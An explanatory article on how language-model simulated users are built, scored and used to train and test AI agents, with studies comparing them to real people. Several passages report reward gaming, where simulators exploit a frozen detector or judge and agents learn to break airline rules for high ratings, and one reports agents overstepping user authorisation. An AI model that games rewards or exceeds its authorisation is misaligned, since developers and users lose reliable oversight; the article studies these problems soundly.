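# Simulated users as stand-ins for human preferences in training AI agents

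## Simulated users in the training of AI agents

A simulated user is a computer program that plays a person talking to an AI system. The program is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instructed to act as a customer, a patient, a student or whoever else the AI system will deal with. Developers use simulated users to test AI agents and, increasingly, to train them. An AI agent here is a language model that talks to a user and may also use software tools, for example to look up a reservation, issue a refund or edit a file. Simulated users belong to a wider class, stakeholder simulators, which also includes models that play colleagues, voters and other people whom an agent's actions affect.

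Developers who train an agent this way assume that an agent that does well with the simulator will also do well with people. Whether it will depends on what the simulator does in training. In one example, a customer with a basic-economy ticket for a morning flight asks an airline's customer-service agent for an afternoon flight instead. The airline's rules forbid changes to basic-economy flights. A good agent refuses the change and offers what the rules do allow, which may be to cancel the ticket and book a new one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a standard test for customer-service agents, uses a case of this kind as an illustration.

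### The training loop

Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes it as trying many different outputs and reinforcing the ones that do well. The agent's *policy* determines its next action from the information it has; for a language model, the policy is the model itself, with its billions of adjustable numbers. A *rollout* is one complete practice conversation. The *reward* is a number that scores the rollout, and an *update* is a small change to the model's numbers that makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

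With a simulated user in place, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a task, which includes a hidden intent, *z*: what the user wants. For the airline, *z* might be "move Friday's flight to the afternoon, or cancel and rebook if that is impossible". The simulator receives *z* and the agent does not.
2. The simulator writes an opening message, x₁. The conversation history, H₁, now contains that message.
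3. The agent reads the history and produces a reply, y₁. Before replying it may call a tool, for instance to look up the ticket, and the result goes into the history too.
4. The simulator reads the reply and writes the next message, x₂. The exchange continues until the simulator produces an end-of-conversation marker or the conversation reaches a turn limit.
5. A program, a judging model or a person gives the whole conversation a reward, R.
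6. The training program updates the agent and draws more tasks.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write the exchange at turn *t* as a pair of random draws. With *z* for the hidden intent, π for the agent's policy and u for the simulator, they are:

yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | z, Hₜ, yₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and everything after the vertical bar is what the draw depends on. The agent's line lacks *z*, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by asking. Training then adjusts the agent's policy to maximise the expected reward, E[R(z, H)], where H is the finished conversation and the average is over tasks and the randomness in both parties' messages. The simulator usually stays frozen during training.

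The symbol *z* comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), in which Suh, Raj and colleagues trained assistants on simulated conversations of up to five turns each. Their judging models receive *z* so that they can score whether the assistant met the user's underlying goal, not just whether its answers look good.

Their update rule, an algorithm called GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the average. Suppose the agent handles the basic-economy customer eight times, and three conversations earn a reward of 1 while the other five earn 0, for an average of 0.375. The update makes the replies in the three successful conversations more likely and those in the other five less likely. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task. A simulated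 customer who is too easy to serve can therefore waste training as well as teach the agent the wrong behavior.

In reinforcement learning, whatever responds to the agent's actions is called the environment. In a conversation, the user is a large part of it. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's "transition function", the rule that determines the next situation from the current one and the agent's latest reply. The agent gets no practice with impatient customers unless some of the simulated ones lose patience.

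### Why developers simulate

People are more expensive and slower than simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 participants to work through 165 customer-service tasks three times over. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, put the average cost of the simulated user at about 6 cents per task. At that price, simulating the user in 100,000 practice conversations would cost roughly 6,000 dollars, and the conversations can run in parallel at any hour.

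Recorded conversations are even cheaper, but as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, a fixed collection may not contain the best strategy, however large it is. A transcript shows only how a customer reacted to what one clerk said. An agent learning by trial and error has to try different replies, and the transcript does not show how the customer would have answered those.

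Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. A developer can test two versions of an agent on the same simulated customer with the same request, whereas a real customer's frame of mind would change between tests. Suh and colleagues add that simulation is safer, because a half-trained agent can't harm a real person by canceling the wrong ticket or giving bad medical advice.

### From dialogue statistics to language models

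Simulated users are older than language models. According to *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, engineers first proposed them for assessing spoken dialogue systems before release, and since the late 1990s have also used them to optimise how those systems manage a conversation. An early simulator by Eckert and colleagues was little more than a table of how often recorded callers gave each answer to each question from the system. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), by Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, described dialogue as a Markov decision process, the mathematical model of states and actions that underlies reinforcement learning. Scheffler and Young gave the simulated caller an explicit goal so that its answers would stay consistent from one turn to the next. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning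 of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained a flight-booking system against three simulators in turn. The system earned 20 points for a completed booking and lost one point for every action it took. They found that a strategy could perform well with the crude simulator used to train it and fail with a better one. Another popular design, described in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), kept track of what the user still had to do on a stack called an agenda. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues replaced handwritten rules of that sort with a neural network that learned from recorded dialogues and produced ordinary sentences. Large language models then made purpose-built simulators optional. As Ni, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Survey on LLM-based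 Conversational User Simulation* (2026), a developer can now generate a rich simulated conversation by prompting a general model. Simulated users of this kind became common in benchmarks and are now spreading into post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that has learned from text into a working assistant or agent.

### How τ-bench works

Much of the recent evidence comes from τ-bench (short for tool, agent and user) or its descendants. Yao and colleagues, at the customer-service company Sierra, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task includes an instruction that gives the simulated customer an identity, a goal and some preferences. One airline customer, for example, wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A language model receives the instruction and plays the customer. The agent does not receive the instruction, but it has the shop's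 or airline's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the database.

A sound conversation with the holder of the basic-economy ticket goes roughly as follows. The customer asks for a later flight. The agent asks for the details it needs, looks up the reservation, finds that the ticket is basic economy and declines to change it. It then checks whether the rules permit a cancellation. If they do and the customer agrees, the agent cancels the old ticket and books a new one, and the simulator outputs its stop marker.

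At that point a program compares the database with the state that the task's writers marked as correct. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer any information that the task required. Each check yields 1 or 0 and the reward is their product, so an agent that leaves the database right but omits a required price gets 0. No language model judges the result, so scoring takes little compute and is hard to sway with flattery. But Yao and colleagues warn that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could cancel the old ticket before the customer had agreed and still finish with the correct database.

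τ²-bench extends the design to technical support, where the customer has to do some of the work. The simulated user gets tools of its own, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, and the reward depends on whether the phone ends up connected. The tighter set-up also leaves the simulator less room to go wrong: when Barres and colleagues had annotators check conversations by hand, they found simulator errors in 47% of the airline ones and 16% of the phone-support ones.

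Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents, but its older tasks are becoming less useful for testing the strongest ones. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that frontier models routinely score above 80% on the airline, shop and phone-support tasks, though the best scored only 37.4% on a new set of banking tasks. The setup is still useful because a developer can turn it into a training environment by using the final score to update the agent.

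### Three jobs that one simulator may do

In τ-bench, a language model writes the customer's messages, a program scores the outcome, and the people who designed the task decide what the customer wants. In other set-ups, a language model may do all three. Zhou and colleagues separate writing user turns from evaluating the agent, and Lin and Tomlin similarly separate designing an environment from designing a reward. Deciding what the user wants, *z*, is a further job that is easy to overlook because *z* is usually in the same prompt as the instructions on how to talk.

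An agent's *principal* is the person or organization whose wishes it is supposed to serve. In the airline case, the principal could be the customer, who wants an afternoon flight, or the airline, which deployed the agent and wants to help its customers within its own rules. The simulated customer's instruction contains only what the customer wants, so the airline's wishes have to be represented in the rules and the reward.

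These jobs can fail separately. For example, a reward may catch every forbidden change while the simulated customer gives the reservation number, preferred flight and payment card in the opening message, then accepts the refusal without objecting. The score is accurate, but few real customers would have that conversation, and the agent gets no practice at asking for missing details or keeping to the rules when someone argues.

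The reward can be wrong even when the simulated customer is perfectly lifelike. A customer who learns that the ticket cannot be changed might decide to keep the morning flight, which leaves both customer and airline content. But if the task defines the correct ending as "old ticket cancelled, new ticket booked", the database check returns 0. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed check can reject a valid alternative in this way. They also note that it gives the same signal for a completed request as for a correct refusal, which a customer would hardly regard as the same experience.

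An agent can also learn to serve the wrong principal when the simulator's messages and verdict are both faithful. A simulator might talk as an airline's customers talk and end by giving the star rating they would give. If the agent learns that waiving the airline's rule earns five stars, the simulator has predicted customers correctly, but the developer has rewarded pleasing the customer in a job where the airline's rules were supposed to limit that. A more realistic simulator would not help, because it would reward the breach just as reliably.

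A simulated user can also have a realistic intent but express it unrealistically. Suh and colleagues took intents from real conversations between people and chatbots and gave them to simulators of very different quality, so an authentic request could arrive in wording no person would use. Even an authentic *z* is only a summary, though, and one with little detail gives the simulator few preferences to act on. Lin and Tomlin call the result "shallow acting". In their example, a simulated shopper told to buy a good first espresso machine accepts any reasonable suggestion, whereas a person would think about having to scrub it every week. The airline customer who "wants an afternoon flight" may likewise have a reason, such as a meeting that ends at noon, that would determine which alternatives are useful.

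A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely it matches real users in what they write and do (behavioural fidelity), how they judge the agent (judgement fidelity) or how much they vary from one another (population fidelity). *Drift* is a growing mismatch between the simulator and real users, which can develop within a conversation, during training or over years. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training against a simulator keeps raising the proxy reward, the score that stands in for what people want, while the real value of the agent's work stalls or falls.

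## How simulated users are built and how their reactions become reward

A developer building a simulated user first has to decide what information to give a language model about the person it will play. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, call this information the context. They distinguish it from the scaffold, which is the program that controls the simulator's input during the conversation, and from the objective, which is the behavior that the model's training rewarded. Most developers change only the context, by writing a prompt for a general assistant model.

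### Role-played simulators

For the airline customer, the prompt would combine the intent with rules of conduct, such as writing one short message at a time and withholding details until the agent asks for them. Developers often add a persona, a short description of the customer's background and manner. Lin and Tomlin give "be concise" and "sometimes make mistakes" as examples. Beliefs are harder to put in a prompt because people can rarely spell them out. Two students who say they know how a piece of linear algebra works may mean quite different things, and a model given only that statement may just imitate the average student who makes it. A persona can also come from records. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise each user's past messages. A simulator given only the summary sounded about as human as one given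 the messages, but its replies were less like what the user actually said.

People also discover some of their preferences during the conversation. A customer may remember a noon meeting only when the agent offers a flight at half past twelve. To imitate this, Lin and Tomlin have experimented with a scaffold that gives the simulator a vague description of its preferences and reveals exact values only when the agent makes a concrete proposal. The reward can then depend on the full preferences while the simulated user acts on the vague description.

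Another easy improvement is to start each practice conversation with a real message. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses the first message from someone's past conversation with a chatbot, and the simulator writes the user's later messages. The agent's first reply therefore answers a real person's wording, but from the second turn on the simulator has to guess how that person would have responded to this agent.

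A model playing a user has been extensively trained to be helpful, and that training can make it break character. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) set up conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role in only 39% of 2,000 trials and answered the question in the rest.

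### Fine-tuning on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues instead trained a simulator, UserLM, on the user's half of real conversations. Chatbots are normally trained to write the assistant's next reply, but UserLM learned to write the user's next message. The training data came from 343,951 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Each conversation with K user messages became K + 1 training examples. In K of these, the model predicts the next user message from everything before it. In the remaining one, it predicts an end-of-conversation marker, so that it learns when people leave, which they usually do without saying so.

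The logs don't record what the users wanted, so GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a summary of the user's goal, which the simulator receives before its first message. Naous and colleagues used summaries that name the goal but omit the particulars, because a developer can't steer the simulator towards a task without any stated intent, and the simulator just copies out a complete one. For the airline customer, the summary would be "wants to change a flight", without the date, the fare class or the fallback. The researchers also got better results starting from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a finished assistant.

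GPT-4o was tested on helping simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But some of the drop may come from flaws in UserLM. It often added demands of its own, and it left out more of the information the assistant needed, conveying about 76% of what was in the tasks, against 85% for GPT-4o.

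### Training a simulator to infer what the user thinks

Fine-tuning of this kind trains a model to reproduce a person's exact words. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong target, since the same person might express the same disagreement bluntly one day and sarcastically the next. In their tests, fine-tuned models picked up the tone of real commenters but frequently took the opposite side.

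HumanLM learns to describe the user's state of mind as well as to write the reply. The description covers six dimensions, which are belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication (for example, whether to assert something or ask about it). The training program picks a dimension, such as stance, and the model writes several candidate descriptions, such as "disagrees with the policy". A judge model reads the person's real reply, compares the candidates side by side, and scores each from 0 to 1 for consistency with that reply. These scores, along with scores for complete replies, become rewards in GRPO, the update rule that compares several attempts at the same task. The separate scores help because an overall score doesn't show which part of a reply was wrong. For example, a reply with the right emotion but the wrong stance can earn as much as one with the right stance but the wrong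 emotion.

Across six collections of real responses, including news comments, book reviews and chatbot conversations, HumanLM beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3%, as scored by a different judge model. But the scores were low, averaging about 13 out of 100. The gain was only 4.3% on the chatbot conversations, which most resemble agent training. Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare their own reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply came closest 41.4% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. The method still guesses at people's states of mind from their text, since nobody asked the original commenters what they had felt.

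### Training a simulator to pass for the real user

Wang and colleagues reward a simulator for being hard to tell apart from the person, in a method they call Turing-RL. A judge model reads some of a user's earlier messages and then two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply looks more like the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

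r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge can't distinguish the simulator from the human, earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or higher earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because the simulator in early experiments learned to look more human to the judge than the human did.

Then 360 people tried to pick out the real reply. They chose the Turing-RL reply 57% of the time on chatbot conversations and 50% on Reddit threads. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so 57% is the worse result. It suggests that the simulator still writes replies that people find more typical of the user than the user's own. Simple fine-tuning had already reached 49% on chatbot conversations, but only 41% on Reddit.

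A single message from a simulated user can seem human even when the whole conversation does not, so Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, score all of the simulated user's messages together. They fine-tune their simulator, UserLM-2.0, on WildChat and then train it with reinforcement learning. It gets reward for conveying the whole task, stopping at the right point and sounding natural, but gets none if it copies out its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or slips into the assistant's role. To judge naturalness, they use a detector, a small classifier that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. A conversation gets the naturalness reward if the detector rates it as more likely real than not.

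When Gul and colleagues trained the detector once and froze it, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, a pattern this particular detector failed to catch. To counter this, they retrain the detector every 25 steps. Half of the new training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run, so each version of the detector is trained on simulated messages that fooled the previous one.

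In one comparison of simulators, a conversation counts as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic mistakes and gets past at least one of three detectors.

| Who plays the user | Task information conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, role-played | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM (2025), fine-tuned | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
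| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The best earlier simulator, from Suh and colleagues, scored 14.1%. Using a poor naturalness reward was worse than using none. Without one, 42.0% of conversations passed as natural, compared with 11.3% with the frozen detector and 14.0% with a judge model that rated naturalness from 1 to 5.

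Even with the retrained detector, reinforcement learning made the simulator easier to tell from real users on a stricter test. Gul and colleagues trained a fresh detector on the finished simulator's output, and on average it gave those conversations a 9.4% chance of being real. The same test gave 25.3% for the simulator before reinforcement learning and 96.4% for real users.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the simulator with written criticism as well as scores. A judge model explains what was wrong with an attempt, the simulator tries again using the criticism, and training compares both attempts. The simulator averaged 0.726 over ten tests of human-like behaviour, up from 0.678 when trained with scores alone.

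### Scripted stakeholders

All of these simulators improvise. A scripted simulator instead has fixed rules for what the person knows and when they will disclose it. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 130 such stakeholders for a benchmark in which agents do the job of an engineer whom a vendor sends to work at a customer's offices. In one task, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box. But the company is losing money because a software script wrongly blames a contractor for some downtime, and the resulting dispute holds up a credit every month. To fix this, the agent has to work out which contract rule applies, confirm it with the cost engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week.

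A small language model decides which topic a question falls under, and the script determines the answer. Each stakeholder has fixed knowledge, which may include misconceptions, and limited patience. Some reveal a fact only after the agent has shown them evidence or had an earlier conversation. Every answered message carries a hidden penalty, which rises when the agent wears out someone's patience or contacts a person it should have left alone.

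Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, use a looser script to test whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. Their "Oracle User" is a language model with a fixed intent and a nearly fixed policy. It responds only when the agent contacts it, agreeing to proposals within the task and refusing others. It answers questions but never volunteers the limits of what it has authorised. If the task were to suggest emails to delete, for example, the Oracle User would refuse a proposal to delete them but wouldn't warn an agent that deleted them without asking. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted this user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't establish that asking made them more careful.

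Scripting mainly makes results more repeatable. Yang and colleagues chose it because swapping the model that plays the user can shift an agent's measured success by several percentage points. A script also lets researchers log exactly which facts an agent obtained, so they can distinguish poor questions from poor engineering. The three leading agents obtained 72–85% of the key facts but delivered only 60–70% of the improvement of an expert's solution. Flattery also won't change an answer that depends only on the question's topic and a few fixed conditions.

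The main drawback is the same rigidity. Zhang and colleagues point out that real principals may give inconsistent instructions, change their minds, negotiate, be unavailable or give way because of how an agent framed its request. People also get tired of confirming things. An agent trained with the Oracle User might learn to ask about everything, since the answers are always available and right, although charging for each message, as FDE-Gym does, would discourage that. Neither paper trains an agent, so this is a guess. Repeated training would also let an agent memorise a script. Yang and colleagues guard against memorised solutions by writing two to seven variants of each scenario with different key facts, but this takes work. Industry experts spent more than 10,000 hours on the whole benchmark.

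### Reward from the outcome

A rule-based check of the final state, like the one in τ-bench, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. FDE-Gym has a graded version, which compares the customer's own business metric, M, before and after the agent's work:

U = (M_delivered − M_unchanged) / (M_expert − M_unchanged)

S = U − C

Here M_expert is the result of a solution written by experts, and C is the total cost of contacting stakeholders. If the unchanged system earns 100, the expert's earns 200 and the agent's earns 170, then U is 0.7, and contact costs of 0.2 reduce the score S to 0.5. An unauthorised action or similar incident cancels any positive U. A program calculates the score, but the result depends on the judgment of the people who chose the metric, wrote the expert solution and set the contact costs. GPT-6 Astra's systems reached 0.8 on 36 of the 95 tasks before contact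 costs were subtracted, but only 9 tasks still counted as resolved afterwards.

### Reward from simulated preferences

Many tasks have no correct final state to check, such as explaining a diagnosis or drafting a letter. The classic solution is to show an annotator two responses to the same request and ask which is better. A simulated annotator is a language model that answers the same question. Developers usually turn these choices into a numerical reward with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response *y* to a request *x* has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y₁ to y₀ depends only on the difference between the scores:

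P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₀)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the scores, the developer trains a reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)), averaged over all the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then uses r as the reward. With simulated annotators, the judge is therefore a model that imitates another model's imitation of people, working from guidelines that the developer wrote.

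Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, the best-known early test of this arrangement, so researchers could try out training methods without paying human annotators. A thousand simulated comparisons cost about $6, instead of $300. The team created 13 simulated annotators by varying the underlying model, the prompt and the examples in it. For training, they also flipped 25% of the choices at random.

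Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human annotator and 68% for one of the single prompts. One good prompt would therefore have been enough if agreement were the only measure.

In training on human preferences, as the reward model's score rose, people preferred the results more often at first and then less often, a pattern called over-optimisation. Training with the noisy pool reproduced this rise and fall. When a single GPT-4 prompt acted as the simulated user, its approval kept rising, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

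Dubois and colleagues attribute this to variability. They measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three, and found rates of 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the pool, 0.43 for the pool with random flips and 0.1 for GPT-4. They hypothesise that inconsistent choices produce a less accurate reward model, which leaves training more errors to exploit. Most of the effect came from the random flips. In the Bradley–Terry model, a flip rate of 25% means that a response the annotators would prefer with probability p wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so a 90% favourite becomes a 70% favourite. The better response still wins more often, but each comparison gives less information about which response is better. However, every curve used the same kind of judge for training and testing, so the GPT-4 curve shows that GPT-4 still judged the responses favourably but not that people would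 have done so.

The pool of simulated annotators with realistic noise best predicted how training would go wrong, but it was worse for training a product. People preferred a model trained on human choices to a fixed reference model 55% of the time, and a model trained on choices from the single GPT-4 prompt 50% of the time. For the model trained on the noisy pool, the figure was 43%, slightly below the 44% for the model before any preference training.

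AlpacaFarm, which trained 7-billion-parameter models on simple, single-turn requests, is now outdated. Current work trains agents over whole conversations with simulated users, typically with GRPO, and often takes the reward directly from a judge model or the simulator without first fitting a preference model.

### Verdicts on a conversation

The simulator can also read a single finished conversation and give it a thumbs up or thumbs down, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. If an assistant model is role-playing the user, the rating reflects that model's idea of what would satisfy such a person. Leniency is a bigger problem here than with pairwise choices, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get a thumbs up. The rating also can't account for problems the user hasn't noticed. For example, a customer may be delighted with a new flight booking because they haven't realized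 it is for the wrong day. Some developers therefore collect the rating after the simulated user has seen the consequences.

A judge model evaluates the conversation without taking part in it, sometimes with access to the hidden intent and a list of criteria. The developer who writes those criteria also influences the judgement. Some judges give one score for the whole conversation, as in Suh and colleagues' work. Others score every reply, and training maximises the average score. The judge also has to be capable enough. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues got very little improvement with a 3-billion-parameter judge and had to use a 14-billion-parameter one, which takes a lot of computing to run after every turn.

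### Satisfaction read from the simulator

To avoid that cost, they have the simulated user rate the agent's replies. Before each message, their simulator writes an assessment of the agent's last reply and keeps it hidden from the agent. The assessment contains a first-person thought, a judgement of whether the agent followed the instructions, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. Training uses the average rating as the reward. Hidden ratings are useful because real users rarely say how satisfied they are. In the WildChat data, users criticised the assistant in about 14% of turns and praised it in about 1%.

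The real users left no private assessments, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 of them from the conversation logs, and the simulators learned to generate similar ones. The simulators' ratings therefore partly reflect Gemini's judgment of what a user probably felt. On 909 separate conversations that people had rated themselves, the trained simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the same models role-playing users without this training. The improvement was smallest for the largest model.

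Naous, Boutilier and colleagues then trained a small assistant with these ratings, which raised the share of checklist requirements it met on a set of realistic tasks from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the same simulator and the 14-billion-parameter judge raised it to 41.1%. Dropping the judge reduced the computation for reinforcement learning by 55%, from 5.48 × 10¹⁹ operations to 2.45 × 10¹⁹, but this doesn't include producing the assessments and training the simulator on them.

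The saving is better supported than the improvement in quality. The assistant reached 40.5% with ratings from a role-played simulator that had no special training, so training the simulator accounted for about one point of the nearly thirteen-point gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the private assessments and also graded the final test, and no people rated the trained assistants.

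## Do simulated users behave like people in conversation?

Behavioural fidelity is how closely a simulated user matches what real users write and do, and measuring it requires records of real conversations. These records are expensive to collect, so developers often ask instead whether the simulated user sounds natural or follows its instructions. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), for example, raters compare real and synthetic conversations without knowing which is which and judge which seems more authentic. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), annotators who had worked in the service industry rated simulated customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism on average, and 99% of their ratings for sticking to the assigned persona were 4 or 5.

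A simulator can write natural messages and follow its instructions but still behave unlike real customers. Suppose 30 of every 100 passengers argue when an airline refuses to change a basic-economy ticket, but the simulator always writes "ok, thanks anyway". An agent trained on those messages never has to deal with an argument. Following instructions can even make a simulator less realistic, since real customers misread things, forget some of what they wanted and give the wrong order number.

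### A comparison with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 participants in the United States. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The participants read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent and typed a stop command when they thought they had finished. Then 31 language models, including UserLM and a version of HumanLM, played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so that only the user changed.

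The researchers compared the users' messages along four dimensions:

- Communication style includes message length, politeness and how often the user just says "ok".
- Information pattern is about how much the user reveals at the start, and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers each message contains.
- Clarification includes expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?".
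- Error reaction includes signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Word lists and text patterns supply the counts. For each measure, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient then compares the simulator's figure, M, with the figure for people, H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. Equal percentages would give a score of 100. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 6.7. The score depends on the ratio of the two percentages, so rare habits count as much as common ones. A simulator that never asks for clarification would score 0 on that measure even if people ask in only 0.8% of their messages.

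The User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four are the average scores within each of the four dimensions. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

| Who plays the user | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
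|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The first row compares the three groups of people with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Style was the weakest dimension for nearly all of them. Newer and more capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only in the GPT family. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

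In one shop task, a human participant and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed only those, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The participant repeated "wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested adding bags to that reservation anyway. Overall, GPT-4o changed its approach or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

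UserLM also averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and used words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's messages. It occasionally opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that these simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, because a customer who supplies every detail and forgives every mistake is easier to serve. But the study did not vary one behaviour at a time, so it doesn't show which one made the difference.

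Agents succeeded less than 63.6% of the time with each of the four models trained specifically to imitate people, including UserLM and HumanLM. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions rather than to greater realism, and the models' low index scores support that explanation. As with UserLM's mathematics and programming tests, a success rate alone doesn't show whether agents failed because the simulated user behaved realistically or because it garbled the task.

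Three limitations make the index a rough guide. Its error-reaction measures count frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The people in the human baseline may be a little too well behaved, because GPT-5 screened the conversations and the researchers kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. The index can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, for instance by telling it to approve broken work or by giving it the wrong goal. The behavioural part of the index didn't reliably drop in response to any of these changes. Their test used long work sessions, such as building web apps, rather than customer service, but a realism score should still drop when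 a simulated user asks for the wrong thing.

Other comparisons confirm that simulated users are too polite. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with an assistant to 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for people. They almost always gave positive feedback and promised to follow the advice, which people rarely did. They also wrote nearly five times as much per message. Both groups explored problems in a similar way, usually settling on a broad plan before going into detail. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the people talked to a mixture of assistants and the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

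### Success rates and calibration error

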